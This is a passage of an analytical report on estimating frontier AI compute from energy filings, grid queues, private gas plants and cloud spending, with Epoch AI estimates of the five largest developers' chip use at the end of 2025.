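The first record is usually a connection request, in which a developer tells the local utility how much power it wants, where and when. The utility passes large requests on to the grid operator, which plans the wider network. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states, describes one such request in *Dayton Supplemental Projects* (2026). The request is for 100 MW near a substation in Adams County, Ohio, in November 2028, growing to 1,300 MW by March 2032. PJM presented it in February 2026, almost three years before the first power was due, but identified the applicant only as a "customer".

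The developer then signs an agreement with the utility. A letter of agreement is a preliminary commitment, while an electric service agreement usually obliges the customer to pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), from the utility group American Electric Power (AEP), explains that AEP's customers now sign service agreements years before opening instead of just before. Outsiders learn about these agreements mostly through rate cases, in which a utility asks its regulator to approve prices and contract terms. The filings give total megawatts and the penalties for withdrawing, but utilities usually keep customers' names confidential.

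A power purchase agreement is a contract to buy electricity from a particular power station, often for ten years or more. Microsoft signed one in 2024 for 20 years of output from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner, Constellation, planned to restart. Such a deal names the buyer and the power station and commits the buyer to pay. But it often covers data centers across a whole region, including existing ones, so an analyst can't safely add its megawatts to the buyer's planned computing capacity.

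Developers that build their own plants also order turbines or engines and apply for an air permit. An order puts money at risk. Anthropic recently bought commitments for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). An air permit gives the plant's location, which an order may not, and often the exact turbine models.

The last figure is measured load, the power that a site actually draws. The *February TAC Report* (2026) from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, gives two totals for large customers. One adds up each customer's own monthly peak to estimate how much approved capacity is running. The other is the customers' highest combined use at any one moment, which was 3,846 MW in February 2025. Neither total shows which company used the power, and ERCOT merges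 some categories with fewer than five customers to protect their data.

| Document | Who files or signs it | What it usually names | Time before operation | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Developer, through a utility | Substation, megawatts, dates | About 2–6 years | Weak |
| Service agreement | Developer and utility | Megawatts, growth schedule, penalties | Up to about 5 years | Strong if leaving is expensive |
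| Power purchase agreement | Buyer and power producer | Power station, length of contract | Varies widely | Strong, but often not tied to a new site |
| Turbine order | Developer or user, and manufacturer | Capacity, delivery date | Often years | Strong, but buyers can resell or move turbines |
| Air permit | Plant owner, often a subsidiary | Address, turbine models | Up to a few years | Permission only |
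| Measured load | Grid operator | Power drawn, mostly as totals | None | Direct measurement |

### Why requests exceed what companies build

By mid-2026, large users had asked ERCOT for more than 438 GW, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Nearly 90% of that was for data centers. The highest total demand ERCOT has ever served is 85.5 GW.

Most of these projects are still proposals. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the 446 GW that ERCOT was tracking in April. Applicants had submitted no studies for 321 GW, ERCOT was reviewing another 94 GW, and 22 GW had met its main requirements. A further 3.2 GW had approval to start but was not yet running. Only 5.9 GW, or 1.3% of the total, was operating.

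Some projects also appear more than once. The research firm Cleanview, quoted by the American Public Power Association, says developers often pursue several sites while intending to build only one, which is known as the "phantom project" problem. A developer that wants 500 MW might ask four utilities for it. Each request looks plausible, but the four queues together show 2,000 MW. Because the utilities withhold the applicant's name, outsiders can't easily remove the duplicates. Identical sizes and opening dates in neighboring territories would suggest a duplicate, though standard building designs could produce the same pattern.

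ERCOT also doubts its own totals. Its preliminary forecast, based on data from utilities, had peak demand reaching 368 GW in 2032, more than four times the record. In May, ERCOT (2026) announced that it had asked the state regulator for permission to adjust the forecast. One proposed method was to apply the rate at which past projects had actually started up.

### What happened when Ohio demanded money

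AEP Ohio, part of American Electric Power, provides a rare before-and-after comparison. In 2023 it stopped accepting new data center connections because requests had overwhelmed it. Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, reports that 50 customers had asked for 30 GW, about three times New York City's peak demand.

In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved a special tariff for data centers. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* lists the tariff's terms. Customers above 25 MW must sign for 12 years, and leaving early costs three years of payments. Those without strong credit must also post collateral equal to half their minimum charges. Anyone who wanted to stay in the queue had to pay for a study first.

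Developers paid for studies covering 13.0 GW. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, less than a fifth of the capacity originally requested.

AEP's own forecast was too high. In September 2025 it multiplied the 13.0 GW of study requests by the tariff's 85% minimum charge and added the result, 11.1 GW, to its long-term projections. Customers signed for about half that. Ohio's manufacturers, who didn't want to pay for unnecessary power lines, had complained that the 13 GW was at least 3.3 GW too high, according to Energy Central. So far the shortfall has been larger than that, though some of the developers who left may come back.

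Signed contracts also far exceed actual use. AEP Ohio has 17.9 GW of data center contracts, including older agreements. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), by the Buckeye Institute, a think tank critical of the tariff, puts the state's data center demand at roughly 0.6 GW in March 2026.

Utilities also differ in what they mean by a signed agreement. In February 2026, AEP's chief executive told investors that its 56 GW of expected new demand was "not speculative" because customers had signed for all of it. But 36 GW of that was in Texas and was backed by letters of agreement, as Utility Dive reported.

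### Discounting a pipeline

An analyst can use these records to discount a list of requests. Suppose a utility has 10,000 MW of data center projects, most of them due to open in 2028. The expected load from each stage is:

Expected load = requested megawatts × share that signs × share that opens on time × share of the requested power it uses

The first rate comes from the Ohio figures. About 43% of the requested megawatts reached a paid study, and about 43% of those reached a contract, so 19% of the requested megawatts reached a contract. ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) gives the other two rates. Among projects that a utility executive had vouched for in a letter, 55.4% of the load due in 2024 was in service by February 2025. Data centers that had opened used 49.8% of the power they had requested.

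| Stage of the invented pipeline | Requested | Signs | Opens on time | Power used | Expected load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 6,000 MW | 19% | 55% | 50% | 310 MW |
| Paid for a study | 2,500 MW | 43% | 55% | 50% | 300 MW |
| Signed agreement | 1,400 MW | 100% | 55% | 50% | 390 MW |
| Operating, from measured load | 100 MW | – | – | – | 100 MW |
| Total | 10,000 MW | | | | 1,100 MW |

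The result is 11% of the headline figure. It may be too low, because ERCOT counts projects with full contracts at 100% and applies the 55% only to those with letters. If every signed project opened on time, the total would be about 1,900 MW. Late projects may still open in 2029 or 2030.

The next step is to convert the load to compute. If these are hyperscalers' sites, with a facility overhead of 1.2, then 1,100 MW supports about 917 MW of IT power. If all of that went to AI chips, the amount of compute would depend on the chip:

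| Chips installed | IT power per H100e | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as estimated for Horinger | 2,100 watts | 440,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 watts | 630,000 H100e |
| Nvidia GB200 | 826 watts | 1.1 million H100e |
| Chips projected for Google's fifth Omaha building, July 2028 | 197 watts | 4.7 million H100e |

The choice of chip affects the compute estimate more than uncertainty about how many projects will open on time. If the Omaha projection is right, an analyst who converted the 2028 pipeline using the H100's figure, the usual one in 2024, would understate its compute about sevenfold. The holder of an electricity contract can therefore get much more compute from the same contract each time it replaces its chips, with no new filing.

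### Private gas plants

More and more developers avoid the queue by putting a gas plant "behind the meter", on their own side of the connection to the grid. They can build such plants without the approval of utilities or grid operators (Fortune, 2026). A site that never connects to the grid won't appear in ERCOT's or PJM's figures, so analysts have to rely on air permits, equipment orders and satellite images.

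Announcements are again a poor guide to operating capacity. By October 2026, developers had announced more than 100 of these plants in the United States, with over 115 GW of capacity. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) reports that Cleanview counted 4.9 GW operating, about 4% of the announced capacity, and 15.8 GW under construction. The Better Data Center Project, which studies data centers' pollution, identified 177 GW of planned gas capacity.

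Cleanview's construction figure calls for some caution. *Bypassing the Grid* (Thomas), the firm's mid-2026 study, reported that 1.2% of about 90 GW, or 1.1 GW, was under construction. In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that this had roughly quadrupled, which would make it a little over 4 GW, far short of 15.8 GW. Cleanview had changed its tracking method by then, so the new method may account for part of the increase.

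The totals are also less independent than they look. Better Data Center Project's *Where is “Bring Your Own Power” being built?* (2026) lists Cleanview and the Environmental Integrity Project among its sources. The Environmental Integrity Project's own count, in *The Power Behind AI*, is 143 GW. Equipment orders come closer to an independent check. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) tracks 75 GW of binding orders. That is much less than the announced total but far more than the capacity now running, so the plans are not mostly hype, even though most of the plants are unbuilt.

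Satellite images can show whether a particular project is being built or operating. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found no noticeable activity there for months, and Fermi had no tenant. In West Jordan, Utah, by contrast, one of the country's largest private power plants began operating with almost no press coverage.

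### xAI's turbines near Memphis

The best-documented private plant powers xAI's Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but most of its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. When xAI arrived there in 2025, Mississippi's environmental agency told the company that generators on trailers needed no permit as long as they ran for less than 12 months. An analyst who knew this could expect that within a year xAI would replace the generators or seek permission to keep them.

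The Mississippi Free Press reported that by February 2026 xAI was running as many as 27 turbines without permits. Data Center Frontier's *BYOP Moves to the Center of Data Center Strategy* reports that in March xAI received approval for 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 GW. Outsiders could use the permit to estimate roughly how much compute xAI intended to run. With a facility overhead of 1.4, 1.2 GW supports about 860 MW of IT power, or 1.04 million H100e if the chips are GB200s. Eight months later, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100e. The permit-based figure is about 30% lower, which is fairly close for an estimate based on one document, especially since the site may also draw on the grid. The match could be partly luck, because xAI doesn't have to run every turbine at once or send all the power to Colossus 2.

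Satellite images from May showed nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, with foundations for many more. On July 30, a state order set retirement dates for the temporary turbines. News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reports that 13 could stay past their original deadline, three of them by up to five months. The extensions suggest that the permanent plant would not be ready in time, although xAI may have wanted to run the temporary turbines alongside it. The order gave outsiders dates that xAI had not announced.

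MZX Tech LLC operates the turbines. NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) gives MZX Tech and xAI the same address in Palo Alto. That address was xAI's own office, so the match is stronger evidence of a connection than the address of a registration agent, which thousands of unrelated companies may share.

### AI, bitcoin or aluminum

It is hard to tell from megawatts alone whether a large load is for AI. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reports that in December 2025, data centers made up 72.9% of ERCOT's 226 GW queue of large load requests and cryptocurrency mines made up 8.8%. Sites combining the two accounted for another 1.2%, and the rest came from hydrogen plants and other industry. AEP counts cryptocurrency ventures as data centers, according to T&D World's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions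 Forecast*.

National figures have the same problem. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to American data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, at 64.4 GW in 2025. That would be enough to run about 37 million H100e, nearly twice the estimated world total, so most of the power must go to something else.

The pattern of use over time is more informative. In Texas, a large customer's transmission charges depend on how much it uses at the grid's peak in each of the four summer months. Bitcoin miners can switch off for those periods and lose little, so ERCOT's forecasters model flexible loads separately on likely peak days, as Butler describes in *Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*. Suppose 70% of miners cut their use sharply at the peak but only 10% of AI data centers do. A sharp cut would then have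 a likelihood ratio of 7 in favor of mining. A steady load would favor AI over mining by 3 to 1, but it would not help rule out an aluminum smelter. An AI site can also switch to its own generators at the peak, which looks the same in grid data as turning off the chips.

It is even harder to tell from electricity use what the chips are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider whether inspectors could use power consumption to tell a large training run from other work. They think this would probably be difficult if a government were trying to cheat, but might be feasible if inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

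### Outside the United States

Much less of this paperwork is public outside the United States. Of the 181 GW of gas plants that BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has tracked worldwide, 165 GW is in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). The country has cheap gas and many planned data centers, but it also publishes an unusual number of permits, so its true share is probably smaller.

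China publishes electricity use by broad sector, which mixes AI with telecommunications and ordinary software. Its state-owned grid companies don't publish a connection queue like ERCOT's, so an analyst can't discount Chinese projects by how far along they are. Even a reliable Chinese power figure would be hard to convert to compute, since a site with smuggled GB200s would have about 2.5 times as much compute per megawatt as one with Huawei's chips.

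### What a power contract says about control

Power documents are more useful for identifying who can stop a data center than who can direct it. The site in the pension fund example would need about 100 MW including cooling. If the operator had built it in Texas, it would exceed ERCOT's 75 MW threshold for a large load. The utility would sign a contract with the operator, and that contract would not have to mention the fund that owns the chips or the developer running its model on them.

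The public may not learn who will use a power plant until months after it is permitted. A 7.5 GW plant in Texas received its air permits in January 2026, but no outsider publicly linked it to Amazon until August. AFP's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) describes how Cleanview made the connection. Amazon had received construction permits, satellite images showed workers clearing the site named in the plant's air permit, and Amazon confirmed the link when asked.

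An energy contract is better evidence when the company that will use the power signs it. Anthropic's purchase of generators shows that it expects to need the power, and owning the equipment may give it some leverage over landlords. But of the 15 GW of compute that Anthropic has contracted, the Better Data Center Project could tie only 5.9–9.6 GW to particular sites.

Energy filings appear earlier than most other indicators, often years before the chips arrive. Their errors are large and mostly overst ​​​​​​​ate demand. Bare requests for power are easy to exaggerate, and big numbers help developers attract tenants and utilities attract investors. A contract with a three-year exit penalty is much harder to fake. The filings are a partly independent check on chip sales, because utilities and air regulators don't start from Nvidia's accounts, but that independence ends once an analyst converts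 the megawatts to H100e.

Governments have the clearest power to interfere. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data center in the connection process, and ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) lists a pause in switching on large ones. Private power plants don't depend on the utility, but states can still obstruct them. New Mexico blocked a pipeline meant to supply a 2.45 GW plant for OpenAI and Oracle. In New Jersey, Nebius is due to deliver computing capacity to Microsoft in nine stages under a $17.4 billion contract. Seven of those stages depend on a gas plant that was still struggling to get an air permit in mid-2026.

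## Cloud market shares and who uses the chips

Analysts who track chips, buildings and power contracts can mostly identify who owns and operates the computing capacity. To find out who uses it, people often look at cloud market shares, which come out within weeks of each quarter's end. Frontier developers rent much of their compute from cloud companies, so a large cloud company looks powerful in AI.

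*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon received 26% of it, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, and Oracle and Alibaba 4% each. A year earlier, the top three had 29%, 20% and 13% (Synergy Research Group, *Cloud Market Share Trends*, 2025). Amazon's share therefore fell by three percentage points and Google's rose by three, but these changes are very weak evidence of who controls AI.

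### What the market shares leave out

The cloud market includes much more than AI. *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share*, a 2017 release from Synergy Research Group, defines the market as rented infrastructure, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts. A dollar spent on a bank's payroll database counts the same as a dollar spent on a training cluster. In late 2025, revenue from renting out AI chips was rising by over 200% a year, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*. The whole market had grown by about 25% a year over the previous two years. A company could therefore lose share of the whole market while gaining share in AI.

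The shares also omit chips that companies use themselves. Google earns no cloud revenue from the chips that run its search engine. Meta has no cloud division, so it doesn't appear in the rankings, although it owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Even for chips that companies do rent out, the table credits the revenue to the company renting them out and doesn't identify the customer. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI (now called SpaceXAI), entered Synergy's top ten for the first time with 3% of the market, or about $5 billion for the quarter. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. If Synergy counts those payments, they make up about three-quarters of SpaceX's cloud revenue, and SpaceX's market share largely reflects a rival developer's demand for chips rather than its own growing strength in AI.

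Anthropic is also in the table, with 2%, because it sells access to its models. Part of what its customers pay goes to SpaceX, so the same chips can contribute to both companies' revenue. CoreWeave and Microsoft probably overlap in the same way. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and Microsoft gets capacity from smaller clouds and rents some of it to its own customers.

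### OpenAI's compute from its power capacity

Epoch AI's Chip Users dataset estimates each developer's use directly. The best evidence is for OpenAI, which disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later, and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The conversion to H100e takes several steps:

| Step | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power disclosed for the end of 2025 | 1,900 MW | – |
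| Adjustment for rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
| Factor for IT power or facility power | 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 |
| Factor for other errors in OpenAI's figure | 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 |
| Estimated IT power | 1,950 MW | 1,441–2,291 MW |
| Compute | 1.74 million H100e | 1.25–2.19 million H100e |

The last step depends on which chips OpenAI uses. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's new chips had the same mix as Nvidia's sales shortly before. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip in a year when a developer added 100 MW, the model would attribute 60 MW to the first chip and 40 MW to the second.

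By the end of 2025, the model gives OpenAI about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. With the power figures used for the pension fund's cluster, that mix provides:

(1.48 × 1 + 1 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) watts = 945 H100e per MW

At that rate, 1,950 MW would support 1.84 million H100e. The published estimate is lower, at 1.74 million, or about 890 per MW, apparently because OpenAI also has some older and less efficient A100 chips.

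The low end of the range comes largely from the 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power. In that case, the company might have had only a little over 1 million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly few.

A second model starts from OpenAI's cloud bill:

H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because the fleet grew throughout 2025, the annual total understates its size at the end of the year. If spending grew at a steady percentage rate, it would have reached an annual rate of about $24.4 billion by the end of December. At $1.70 per H100e per hour, that would pay for 1.64 million H100e, which matches the model's central estimate. At $1.50, it would pay for 1.86 million. The model draws the price and the pattern of growth from ranges, and its 90% interval is 1.14–2.41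 million.

The two models agree closely for 2025, but this may be partly luck. For the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 H100e, almost a third more than the power model's 384,000. The models also probably aren't independent, because OpenAI published the power figures itself, and press reports of a private company's cloud bill usually come from the company or its investors.

Neither model shows how OpenAI used the compute. Reported figures suggest that in 2025 it used about half for research and training and half for inference. A developer could move chips from serving customers to research if it were willing to lose the revenue, so its total compute may be a better measure of its power than either half.

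### A rival's estimate of Anthropic

The main source for Anthropic's computing capacity in 2025 is a memo from OpenAI to its investors. OpenAI estimated in the memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, or 74% of OpenAI's own capacity, according to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. But Anthropic reportedly spent only $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI.

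Timing explains part of the difference, because the memo gives capacity at the end of the year while the bill covers all twelve months. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, which would have needed roughly 0.3 GW. If its capacity then grew at a steady rate to 1.4 GW while OpenAI's grew from 0.6 GW to 1.9 GW, Anthropic's average for the year would have been about 63% of OpenAI's. For its bill to be only 42% of OpenAI's, Anthropic would have had to pay a third less per gigawatt or add most of its capacity late in the year.

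Both explanations are plausible. Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Its largest known site, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, had over 600 MW of IT power by late 2025, so a lot of capacity could have arrived after Anthropic had paid most of the year's bills. Trainium2 chips also provide less compute per watt than Nvidia's Blackwells, which would make a gigawatt of them cheaper to rent. But this difference in efficiency probably explains little of the gap, because the estimates imply about 865 H100e per MW for Anthropic's whole fleet and 890 for OpenAI's.

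The two companies' bills may also cover different things. Anthropic pays for the chips that run its models on other companies' clouds, whereas OpenAI didn't pay for those that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. This should have raised Anthropic's bill relative to OpenAI's, which makes the 42% harder to explain. Anthropic's bill is also uncertain, because Epoch AI based the company's 2025 finances on press reports of its December projections, not on its accounts.

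The remaining possibility is that the memo was wrong. OpenAI wanted investors to believe that its larger fleet gave it an advantage, so it had a reason to understate Anthropic's capacity. Yet its figure for Anthropic is higher than the spending data suggest, and a claim against the speaker's own interest usually deserves some extra weight.

The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic was not clearly against OpenAI's interest, because a high starting figure hurt one of the memo's arguments but helped another, that OpenAI's lead was widening. The memo forecast that Anthropic would have 3–4 GW by the end of 2026. Growing from 1.4 GW to 3.5 GW would be a 2.5-fold increase, slower than OpenAI's recent tripling. If Anthropic had started from 0.8 GW, or 42% of OpenAI's capacity, the same forecast would mean more than fourfold growth, and Anthropic would appear to be catching up.

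Epoch AI uses the memo but allows for error, with a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. Assuming that Trainium2 chips account for about half of the power, it estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100e. Data center capacity provides a partly separate check. The Indiana campus had around 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably uses had another 200,000. Anthropic also rents many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere, so a total of over 1 million is reasonable.

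Anthropic has since said, in a 2026 announcement with Amazon, that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips. Those chips alone amount to at least 656,000 H100e and about 0.87 GW of IT power. Some of them arrived after December, but a year-end total of 0.8 GW for all of Anthropic's chips still looks too low. The announcement supports the memo over a simple reading of the spending ratio.

News coverage can hide where a figure like this came from. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* states that Anthropic "reported 1.4 gigawatts", but the figure was OpenAI's estimate. A reader could easily mistake the article for confirmation of OpenAI's memo.

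### The five largest users

Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover five developers. The shares below assume that about 16 million H100e were operating worldwide:

| Developer | H100e | 90% interval | Share | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% | An estimated share of Google's chips |
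| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% | OpenAI's memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% | An estimated share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% | Known data centers |

For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000–787,000. That estimate includes a one-in-three chance that some of the second phase of Colossus 2 was already running. The range is narrow either way because SpaceX has disclosed how many chips are in its main data centers.

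OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is very uncertain. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind, and about a 90% chance that it had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI is more confident than this that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic, partly because OpenAI raised about 50% more money in 2025.

The table includes no Chinese developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that this largely reflects Epoch researchers' familiarity with the American industry. Epoch AI believes the five developers listed had the most compute of any, but a Chinese laboratory with less compute could still have a model near the frontier.

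### Why Google DeepMind and Meta are hard to estimate

OpenAI pays another company for cloud computing, so there is some chance that outsiders will learn how much it spends. Google can move chips between its search engine and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, without a transaction with another company. Outsiders know Google's total chip holdings only roughly, and their estimates of DeepMind's share are largely guesses.

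Epoch AI begins with the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 and estimates that 69% of them, or 3.42 million H100e, were running. Google's chief financial officer had said that about half of its computing capacity for AI went to its cloud business. That doesn't mean DeepMind used the other half. The cloud business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies, while Google's internal half includes advertising, maps and translation. The calculation therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half:

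DeepMind's share = 50% × 35% + 50% × 57% = 46%

This gives 1.58 million H100e. The 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and the 57% from 40% to 80%. It isn't clear whether Google's "half" referred to power, money or computing speed.

Spending figures give a rough check. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $16.8 billion in 2025 in expenses that it describes as mainly shared AI research and development. OpenAI's research and development expenses were about $19 billion. Google pays less for compute because it designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. DeepMind could therefore have had as much research compute as OpenAI, unless it spent a larger share of the money on staff.

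The estimate also shows how much more compute Google could give DeepMind. Google's other internal products used about 43% of the internal half, or 0.7 million H100e. Google could move those chips to DeepMind without breaking any customer's contract, though this might badly hurt its advertising business. OpenAI has no similar reserve inside a parent company. Two developers with equal compute today may therefore differ a lot in how much they could have next month.

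A similar problem arises with Meta, which uses some of its chips for recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Meta had about 1.72 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Industry analysts estimated in off-hand remarks on a podcast that 50–60% went to recommenders. Epoch AI assumes that Meta Superintelligence Labs had between 33% and 80% of the compute and calls this range rough.

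Meta had also signed large contracts to rent chips, but a contract's announced value doesn't show how much was already running. CoreWeave, one of the companies Meta rented from, reported that two customers provided 45% and 20% of its $2 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and that no other customer provided more than 10%. The two were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, so Meta was spending at a rate of at most $800 million a year there, about a third of the $2.3 billion a year that its contract would eventually cost. Epoch AI concluded that rented chips added only about 90,000 H100e to the laboratory's total.

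### Models on other companies' clouds

The 2025 estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. OpenAI may be unable to redirect these chips. They could have amounted to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own fleet, or another 430,000 H100e.

The estimate for Anthropic includes compute used for sales through other companies' clouds, because Anthropic pays for the chips and counts all the customers' payments as revenue. Anthropic then gives the cloud companies a share, reportedly $360 million in 2025. Epoch AI infers that these sales brought in roughly $1 billion and used about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

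The choice of rule affects the comparison between the two developers. The published estimates put Anthropic's compute at 68% of OpenAI's. Removing this compute from Anthropic's total would lower the figure to about 61%. Including it for both companies, using the high estimate for Microsoft, would lower it to about 55%. Excluding it makes sense when asking who can train the next model, but not when asking whose models people depend on.

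Payments don't show which company should be credited with the chips, because the terms can change while the chips are used in the same way. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but received none after the two companies renegotiated in April 2026.

### Most AI compute goes elsewhere

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 30% of all the AI compute ever sold, but their share of running compute was higher because sold chips take time to install. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million H100e were running and the five had 38%. If it took two quarters, only 12 million were running and the five had roughly 47%. Their share would be 51% without adjusting for the fact that a longer delay also means fewer of Google's and Meta's chips were running. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the five probably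 had less than half.

The rest supported recommender systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and models for images, biology and robotics, among other things. Some of it could quickly become frontier compute if its owners sold it to a frontier developer, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1. The five developers' share therefore measures the compute they were using, which may be less than they could obtain.

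Their share is probably rising in 2026. The evidence is strongest for Anthropic, whose filings for its stock market listing gave quarterly figures. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $17 billion, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs were 58% of revenue. Compute therefore cost about $9.9 billion that quarter, more than Anthropic spent in all of 2025.

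Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put the company's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, or an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent nearly 80% of that average on compute in its latest quarter, although OpenAI's bill has probably been growing during the year too. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts OpenAI's growth at threefold. These figures now cast doubt on the memo's claim that OpenAI's lead was widening.

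Spending is a much worse guide to compute in 2026 than it was in 2025, because some prices have risen sharply. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwells, to Google for $920 million a month from October. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, around three times what long contracts typically cost in August 2025. Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for 3 million H100e at $1.50 an hour, but only 1 million at $4.50. Anthropic has many older contracts, so the actual number is probably in between.

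Power forecasts don't depend on prices. Some outside analysts expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI thinks would mean about four times as much compute as a year before. If so, and if the world's compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Li found, the two developers' combined share will rise from about 18% to 28%. At those rates, their share would double in about 19 months, and within a few years their compute could grow only about as fast as the industry makes chips. These are forecasts, however, and they put Anthropic's capacity much higher than OpenAI's memo did.

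A developer's share can also fall when it rents its chips to others, and a table of chip owners would not show the change. By mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in its two Colossus data centers, but renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic left SpaceXAI with roughly 1.1 million or less. The contract with Google takes away another 280,000.

### Errors, delays and shared sources

Estimates of who uses the chips indicate control better than ownership or cloud market shares do, because they identify the company that decides what the chips are used for. They would include the developer that rents the pension fund's cluster if anyone learned of its bill. At $2 an hour per H100e, the bill for the cluster's 50,000 H100e would be $876 million a year. An outsider who knew the bill but guessed a price of $1.50 would estimate 67,000 H100e. The estimates also don't show whether a supplier has the right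 to take back the chips it rents out.

The published intervals extend about 25–30% either side of the central estimate for OpenAI, and from 36% below to 61% above it for DeepMind. No developer has yet disclosed a full count of its chips that could be used to check them. The intervals for DeepMind and Meta rely so much on judgment that another careful analyst could reasonably choose quite different ones.

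The figures for December 2025 came out in September 2026. A developer that quadruples its compute each year would have grown about 2.6-fold in the meantime, so the order of the five may already have changed. Cloud market shares are much more current, but they don't help much because they don't measure who uses the chips.

Some of the inputs are also easier to distort than others. A false figure in Anthropic's prospectus could bring lawsuits from shareholders, so the 2026 spending data are fairly hard to fake. OpenAI's memo was a sales document and had no comparable check.

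Several of the estimates share sources with the chip counts. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta are fractions of Epoch AI's ownership totals, so an error in Google's TPU count would affect both Google's ownership and DeepMind's use. The estimate for OpenAI is more independent because it uses Nvidia's sales only to determine the mix of chips. The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo from OpenAI, a competitor, for power capacity and on Amazon's data centers for the mix of chips. If Anthropic disclosed its capacity, that figure could replace the memo's and show how accurate the memo was.

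## Finding who can cut off access

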